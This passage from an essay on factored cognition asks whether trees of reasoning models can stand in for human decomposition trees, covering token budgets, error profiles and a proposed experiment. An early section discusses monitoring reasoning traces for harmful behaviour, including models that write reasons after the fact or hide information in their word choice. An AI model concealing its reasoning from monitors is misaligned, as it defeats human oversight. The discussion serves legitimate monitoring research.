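When the answer can't be tested this way, an inspector has to rely on the trace as evidence. Davies and Bearman list five conditions for monitoring traces for harmful behavior, and three of them apply to any inspector: the trace must exist and be necessary for the work, people must be able to read it, and it must reflect the reasoning. Someone building a tree can test the first condition by running similar nodes without a trace, as Dhoot did. If the worker does just as well without one, its trace is weak evidence of how it got the answer.

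The reasoning must also be readable. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) treats whether a person can follow the text as a separate question from whether the text is faithful. The UK institute could generally understand Astra's compressed style, but found more phrases with unclear meanings than in earlier models' reasoning. The inspector also needs the trace itself, but some developers show outsiders only a summary. On long tasks in the institute's tests, up to 80% of the summaries were missing.

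No single test can establish that a trace is faithful. Davies and Bearman distinguish three ways a trace can be unfaithful. The model may write reasons for an answer it has already settled on, it may need the written steps to reach its answer even though the words don't reflect what it is computing, or it may hide information in its choice of words. Each calls for a different test. A builder can at least check for the first by removing a suggestion from the node or asking the question in its opposite form. If the answer to the van question changes when the library director's preference is removed, the inspector has evidence that the preference influenced the answer, even if the trace didn't mention it.

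Another option is to answer the question in a large node and split it afterwards only to check the answer. The root worker in the two-node tree could return its five estimates along with its answer, and fresh workers who don't know about the comparison could check each one. Whether a resale value is correct doesn't depend on how the model reached it, so this works even if the trace is unfaithful. It also keeps the advantage of letting a strong worker see the whole problem. If models do the checking, they may make the same errors as the first worker.

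In Ought's experiment with film reviews, an expert who had read everything made a claim, and people who had read almost nothing checked its parts. The structure is the same here, so the experiment's failures show what to expect. Workers who check five estimates one at a time will not notice that the root worker left out the cost of parking. Omissions need a separate check, such as asking a fresh worker to list the costs of owning a van without showing it the first list.

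Questions of overall judgment, such as whether a review is favorable on balance, remain the hardest to check. No program can test the answer, and a strong model may reach it in a few steps that it doesn't need to write down. The reasons it gives may be sensible but not the ones that led to its answer. Splitting should be most valuable here, because it limits what can influence each part, but Ought's experts found that evidence that builds up over several paragraphs was the hardest to divide into steps.

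## Whether a tree of reasoning models can stand in for a tree of people

Ought built its trees out of people to learn how much people could achieve by splitting a question. One of those trees ran for more than two months, whereas a tree of reasoning models can finish in minutes and run again with a different split an hour later. If models could stand in for people, researchers could repeat the human experiments thousands of times at little cost. But models can stand in for people only if the two are alike in the ways that affect the result.

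### What it would mean for workers to be equivalent

A model and a person could be equivalent in time, the share of nodes they get right, reasoning depth, or error profile. Matching them on one of these usually leaves them different on the others.

Suppose a person attempts 100 nodes, with 15 minutes for each. Fifty are long calculations, and fifty require a judgment about a short passage. An experimenter then gives the same nodes to a model three times, each time setting its limits to match the person in a different way. All the numbers are invented.

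| | Person | Model with equal time | Model with equal success rate | Model with equal reasoning depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time per node | 15 minutes | 15 minutes | 40 seconds | 5 seconds |
| Dependent steps at 80% success | 180 | 20,000 | 2,000 | 180 |
| Calculations right, out of 50 | 30 | 50 | 49 | 30 |
| Judgments right, out of 50 | 45 | 28 | 26 | 24 |
| Success rate | 75% | 78% | 75% | 54% |
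| Nodes left blank | 15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The model with the same success rate as the person makes 24 of its 25 errors in judgments, compared with five of the person's 25, a difference that a test reporting only a score would not show. None of the settings reproduces the person's error profile. Even a setting that did could have a different success rate, since a worker who made half as many errors of every kind would have the person's profile but get 87.5% right.

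How closely the models need to match people, and in what respect, depends on what the tree is for. If the goal is only to get good answers, only the success rate matters. Testing whether a group can solve what no member could solve alone requires keeping each worker's reasoning depth below what the root question needs. Predicting where a tree of people would go wrong requires workers with the same error profile as people, which is the hardest match to achieve.

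### Questions that take both people and models longer

Researchers usually count the tokens in a model's trace rather than measure its running time, which also depends on the computer. In *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2025) compared these counts with the time people took on the same problems. According to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*, they used seven kinds of task. Arithmetic took the least effort from both people and models, and the ARC puzzles, in which the solver infers a rule from pairs of colored grids and applies it to a new grid, took the most.

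*Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) reports correlations between the time people took on problems and the length of DeepSeek R1's reasoning traces. Within a task, the correlation averaged 0.57, which leaves about two thirds of the variation between problems unexplained. Between tasks it was 0.97, but that figure compares only seven task averages.

The study drew three critical letters to the journal that published it. *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment* (Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues, 2026) objected that the study assumed its correlations were causal. According to Hu and Wang, Vankov's group changed the effort setting of a reasoning model, gpt-oss-120b, and found almost no effect on accuracy in five of six tasks. The model also wrote long traces for sums like 2 + 2, which suggested that long traces might be a learned habit.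 Dujmović compared birds with cars to argue that two systems can behave alike but use different mechanisms. Hu suggested in an earlier letter that the text of a trace may help a model produce its next words without representing the computation behind them.

De Varda and colleagues replied to each letter. They argued that the correlation is a real pattern that needs explaining, whether or not people and models share a mechanism. They also argued that a trace can reflect how much work a problem takes without recording the reasoning faithfully, and that traces are linked to accuracy.

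For a decomposition tree, Dujmović's objection matters least, because the worker above receives only the answer, not the mechanism that produced it. The objection about causes matters more, because if extra tokens do not improve a model's answers, giving it a smaller token budget is not like giving a person less time.

Later studies found the same correlation on some tasks but not on others. In *AI Reasoning Effort Mirrors Human Decision Time on Content Moderation Tasks*, Davidson (2025) had 1,854 people choose which of two invented social media posts was more likely to break a content policy. Across nearly 30,000 pairs, three reasoning models wrote more about the pairs that took people longer. In *Pseudowords as probes*, Chen, Loca and colleagues (2026) had people and models judge the meanings of made-up Italian words, for example whether "enfi" or "mavinchi" is closer to the word for alcoholism.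 But they found no reliable relation between R1's token counts and human response times, though each experiment had only 50 questions.

Even where the correlation holds, no single rate converts minutes of human work into tokens. In Davidson's experiment, people took 15.1 seconds per pair of posts on average, while OpenAI's o3 used 303 reasoning tokens, Gemini 2.5 Pro 898 and Grok 4 about 1,600. At those rates, 15 minutes of human work would correspond to 18,000 tokens for o3 and 95,000 for Grok. The rate also changes with difficulty. When both posts used the same slur, or neither used one, the time people took rose by about 40% of the median, while token use rose by about 60% of the median for Gemini, 100% for o3 and 280% for Grok.

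### Questions that both get wrong

*Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (Arthur, 2026) examines errors as well as effort. Given the beginning and end of a very short story, 120 people and seven reasoning models chose the better of two explanations for what happened in between. People were right 82.5% of the time on the questions that R1 got right and 47.8% on those it got wrong, close to the 50% expected from guessing. On questions that at least three quarters of the models missed, people were right 48.7% of the time.

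People and models found many of the same questions hard. Part of this overlap may come from the answer key, because a question that most models get wrong and people can only guess at may not have a clear answer. Also, with only two options, any two workers who are both wrong must have chosen the same answer, so the study cannot show whether they erred for the same reason.

*Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* looks more closely at the kind of mistake, using questions about causes. When either rain or a sprinkler could have made a lawn wet, learning that the sprinkler was on makes rain less likely, but people typically lower their estimate too little. Most of the models did not share this bias. They reasoned more strictly by rule, whereas people seemed to allow for causes that the question did not mention. In a tree, strict reasoning would help on nodes that contain all the relevant information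 but could hurt on nodes that leave some out.

*Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) argues that people and language models share mechanisms in everyday reasoning. But the evidence is too mixed to assume that a model's errors on a given kind of node resemble a person's, even when both find the same nodes difficult.

### How long people and models keep going before they fail

A worker who is getting nowhere can stop or carry on. Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, reanalyzed the data from de Varda and colleagues to see how long failed attempts last. The main measure was

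*d* = (average log *t* on wrong attempts − average log *t* on right attempts) / *s*

where *t* is a person's time or the length of a model's trace, and *s* is the standard deviation of log *t*, which measures how much attempts vary. If *d* is positive, wrong attempts tend to last longer. On the ARC puzzles, *d* was between 1.47 and 3.13 for the four models with the most data, and −0.10 for people.

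Those figures partly reflect the difficulty of the puzzles, so Wang also compared attempts at the same puzzle. Based on the paper's coefficients, successful human attempts lasted about 27% longer than failed ones, whereas failed model traces were about 31% longer than successful ones. In the overall figure for people, the effect of difficulty almost cancels out the longer successes.

The records of people's work on the grids explain part of the difference. The median number of edits to the grid was 16 in the fastest quarter of failed attempts and 79 in the slowest. Some people seem to have given up early, while others worked hard and still failed.

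The study's main weakness is that it had only one attempt by each model at each puzzle. On any one puzzle, Wang was therefore comparing different models, such as one that succeeded with a short trace and one that failed with a long one. This comparison cannot show whether a model's long attempts fail more often than its own short ones. Marjanović and colleagues found that R1's longer attempts did fail more often on many problems, but only beyond a certain length.

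The human data have a similar gap because they do not identify the participants. Conscientious people may both take longer and solve more puzzles, so the pattern could appear even if nobody gave up. The models were also weak at these puzzles. Of the four with the most data, R1 did best, solving about 20%, while QwQ-32B solved 5%. Wang tested only open models, so stronger private ones may behave differently.

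The pattern was weaker on other tasks. On short stories that called for physical or social intuition, *d* was 0.59 to 1.42 for the models and 0.07 for people. On a test of reasoning about relations, each model made only five to eight errors, and the direction of the models' result depended on the statistical method.

People, too, are sometimes faster when they are right. In *Cognitive Performance Under AI Advice*, which tested decisions in organizations, people's right answers to a given scenario were about 5.8% faster than their wrong ones. *Quantifying the speed-accuracy trade-off of large language models*, which used exam questions in oral surgery, found a similar pattern in o3, whose median time was 2.0 seconds for a right answer and 2.5 for a wrong one. GPT-4o, which does not reason at length, showed no difference. That study compared answers to different questions, so the questions'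 difficulty could explain the result.

### Blank answers and wrong answers

If the puzzle results carry over to trees, a person short of time will tend to give up on a hard node, while a reasoning model will tend to persist and return a wrong answer. Nobody has tested this at the nodes of a tree.

The difference could matter a great deal between workers with the same success rate. Suppose a tree needs five right subanswers, and every worker is right 80% of the time. People leave 15% of nodes blank and get 5% wrong, while models get 20% wrong. If the errors are independent and the root worker always combines the subanswers correctly, the results are as follows.

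| Result at the root | Tree of people | Tree of models |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 32.8% | 32.8% |
| Wrong answer | 11.6% | 67.2% |
| Unfinished | 55.6% | 0% |

The root worker can also pass a blank node to somebody else. If the root worker keeps doing this until every node has an answer, and each new person does as well as the last, the tree of people is right 74% of the time. But asking more people won't help if a node is blank because nobody can do it.

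Ought's trees of people often did not finish, which looked like a weakness of the method. A tree of models will nearly always finish, but that alone does not make its answers better. An experimenter who compared only completed trees would miss many of the human failures but count nearly all of the model failures.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that models settle on answers instead of leaving questions open. Six models could each submit up to 999 answers per question without being told whether any was right. On four of five sets of questions, at least 92% of runs ended because the model kept submitting essentially the same answer, not because it had used up its budget. However, some of those answers were right, and the prompt always invited another attempt, so the experiment does not show what models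 would do if they could mark a question as unfinished. A tree can give them that option, but in earlier tests, models differed widely in how readily they used it.

### When the root worker does not need the tree

An experimenter might give a reasoning model one of the SAT reading questions that Ought used in Mosaic and allow it to split the question. If the model instead reads the passage and works out the correct answer in its own trace, the tree has only one node. No worker depends on another, so the experiment tests the model and not factored cognition.

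Requiring the model to split the question would not necessarily help. It could send out five subquestions, ignore the replies and return the answer it had already worked out. Someone looking at the tree would see five subanswers and a correct result, and might credit the split. The experimenter can check for this by replacing the subanswers with blanks. If the root worker still gets the question right, it did not need the subanswers.

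Hiding the passage from the root worker makes it harder for that worker to answer without the tree, but a model may have read the passage during training. The judges in Ought's film-review experiment had little information beyond the quotations, whereas a model shown the same quotations might remember the rest of the review.

The experimenter could also choose questions that are too much for any one worker, as OOLONG-Pairs is for GPT-5. Such questions test whether splitting works for workers of that strength. But success on them does not show that people with 15 minutes each could answer them, since a piece small enough for a reasoning model may be far too large for a person.

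Some failures in a tree of models are more likely than others to occur in a tree of people. In the staged mathematics problems that Bu and colleagues tested, a person at a later stage would also have lacked whatever the first stage left out. A tree of models can therefore be an inexpensive way to find splits that lose something important, even if its success rate doesn't predict how well people would do.

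### Limiting how much a model can reason

A natural remedy is to give each model a smaller reasoning budget, so that the root worker has to rely on the others. *Reasoning Tokens and Thinking Budgets* (Laurent, 2026) describes the controls that developers offer. OpenAI has an effort setting, Google has a token budget for Gemini 2.5, and Anthropic is replacing its token budget with an effort setting on its newest models.

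Hu and Wang tested the effort setting of two open OpenAI models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, on six tasks. On arithmetic, the traces were about as long at low effort as at high effort. Trace length varied more with the setting on tasks that needed longer traces, but the differences were still small compared with those between tasks. The correlation between trace length and human times across tasks was 0.89 at all three settings. Hu and Wang conclude that the setting limits how much a model may write, and that training has already determined how the model divides its effort among problems.

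A ceiling doesn't affect traces that never reach it, so a lower setting would leave a model just as strong on easy nodes and weaken it only where it needed a long trace. The study covered two models from one family, and its statistical tests were inconclusive. But Arthur found something similar with gpt-oss-20b. High effort raised its accuracy from 53.8% to 69.2% on the hardest third of questions for people, but gave no such advantage on the easiest third.

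Other models respond much more strongly to the effort setting. In *AI agents are sensitive to nudges*, GPT-5's reasoning on one task cost nearly 30 times as much at low effort as at minimal effort, and about 100 times as much at medium. The amount of reasoning at "low effort" varies by model, so the setting cannot serve as the equivalent of a time limit.

A fixed number of tokens is a clearer limit, but it may interrupt a model's reasoning without making the model reason more briefly. A person who knows they have 90 seconds can skip checking and guess. A model that does not plan for its limit may do much worse, as happened with long reasoning under Ma and colleagues' 700-token limit.

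A token limit also applies only to what the model writes. A person's 15 minutes include reading time, but a model reads the whole node before it starts its trace, so it can use the entire budget for reasoning. Experimenters would have to limit the length of the node's text as well, as Ought did with its character caps.

A single limit on trace length will not suit every node. *Critical Thinking* (Lee et al., 2025) found that the trace length at which a model is most likely to be right was greater for problems in which the model had to track a longer sequence of changes, but not for problems that only had more possible states. A limit that suits a simple lookup could therefore make a long calculation impossible.

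McFadyen and colleagues measured how much six models gained from much larger budgets. A budget covers everything a model reads and writes while working on a question, including tool use.

| Questions | Usual budget in tokens | Larger budget | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
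| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems, and most of these budgets are far larger than a node would need. Still, the results show why a limit changes where errors occur as well as how often. Keeping models to the usual budget lowered their scores by about 12 points on the expert questions and hardly at all on the medical ones. In a tree with both kinds of question, the limit would therefore increase the share of errors made on the expert ones.

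Newer models usually did better at large budgets, mainly because they solved harder tasks and solved them more reliably. A budget limit that made one model comparable to a person would therefore have to change for the next model. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting results over a range of budgets and comparing models at the same budgets. An experiment with trees could do the same, and test people under several time limits.

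Even a budget of zero reasoning tokens may not weaken the newest models enough, since GPT-6 Astra can solve some hard competition problems without writing any reasoning. Token counts are an imperfect measure of work in other models too. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes a study of open reasoning models in which 30% to 60% of the reasoning steps had minimal effect on the models' answers to mathematics questions. Removing half of them barely reduced accuracy.

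An experimenter can set a model's token budget so that it fails about as often as a person on a particular kind of node. Finding that budget requires testing people and models on the same nodes, because no formula converts a person's minutes into a model's tokens. Even with the budget matched, the model may still fail on different nodes from the person, or return wrong answers where the person would leave blanks.

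### A matched experiment

An experiment to settle the question could start with 40 root questions, each with a prepared tree of five nodes. Half would require calculating or applying rules, and half would require judgment. The experimenters would write new passages for the questions, so that no model could have seen them in training. They would also fix the splits in advance, because if workers chose their own, people and models would face different subquestions, and a difference in their answers could come from the splits.

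Every worker at a node would see the same text and could either answer or mark the node as unfinished. Nodes that depend on subanswers would run twice, once with correct subanswers, so that any error was the worker's own, and once with the subanswers that the people or models below had returned, to show how errors spread.

At each node, ten different people would work under each of two time limits, 90 seconds and 15 minutes. The 2,000 attempts per limit would take at most 50 hours at 90 seconds (about as much work as Ought's Relay experiment) and 500 hours at 15 minutes, not counting the second run of some nodes. Each model would make ten attempts at every node under each of five conditions: no trace, a trace limited to 500, 2,000 or 8,000 tokens, and a trace with no limit.

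The experimenters would assign the budgets at random, as Wang proposes for testing reasoning models. The quantity to measure is

*p*(correct | do(*B* = *b*), model, item)

which is the chance of a right answer when the experimenter sets the budget *B* to *b* for a given model and question. The "do" distinguishes this from observing how much a model happens to write. If accuracy rises with the budget, extra reasoning helps on average even though some long traces end in errors. If accuracy levels off while the traces keep growing, the extra reasoning is mostly wasted.

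Ten attempts at the same node would help separate a model's slips from its hard steps. This is more difficult with people, who remember a node they have already seen, so the experimenters could give some people several versions of it with different names and numbers. They would also have to allow for calls to one model sharing hard steps, while different people tend to have different ones. In that respect, a tree of models is closer to HCH, which uses copies of one person, than Ought's trees of different people were.

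Coders would sort the errors into the same seven kinds as in the museum rental example, without knowing whether an answer came from a person or a model. They would use the same tests for unclear cases and put unfinished nodes in a separate group.

Each worker would also attempt the root questions alone, with as much time or as many tokens as the whole tree. For models, how they use the tokens matters. McFadyen and colleagues found that replacing one long attempt with ten shorter ones, on the same total budget, raised the chance that at least one attempt was right from 41.7% to 60.6% on Humanity's Last Exam, but only from 62.5% to 65.3% on FrontierMath. The lone model should therefore try both arrangements, though choosing among the shorter attempts without using the answer key would require a vote or some other method.

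The experimenters could then use half of the root questions to find the budget at which a model gets single nodes right as often as people do in 15 minutes. On the other half, they would compare complete trees of people with complete trees of the model at that budget. If the trees were right equally often and left about as many questions unfinished, models could stand in for people on similar questions. If the success rates at single nodes still matched but the trees gave different results, the cause would be the kinds of errors or how they were distributed across the nodes.

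A smaller study could begin without new volunteers because the human data Wang used are public. Researchers could run the same models ten times on each puzzle at several budgets. This would show whether a model's failed attempts last longer than its successful ones, though it would not test a tree.
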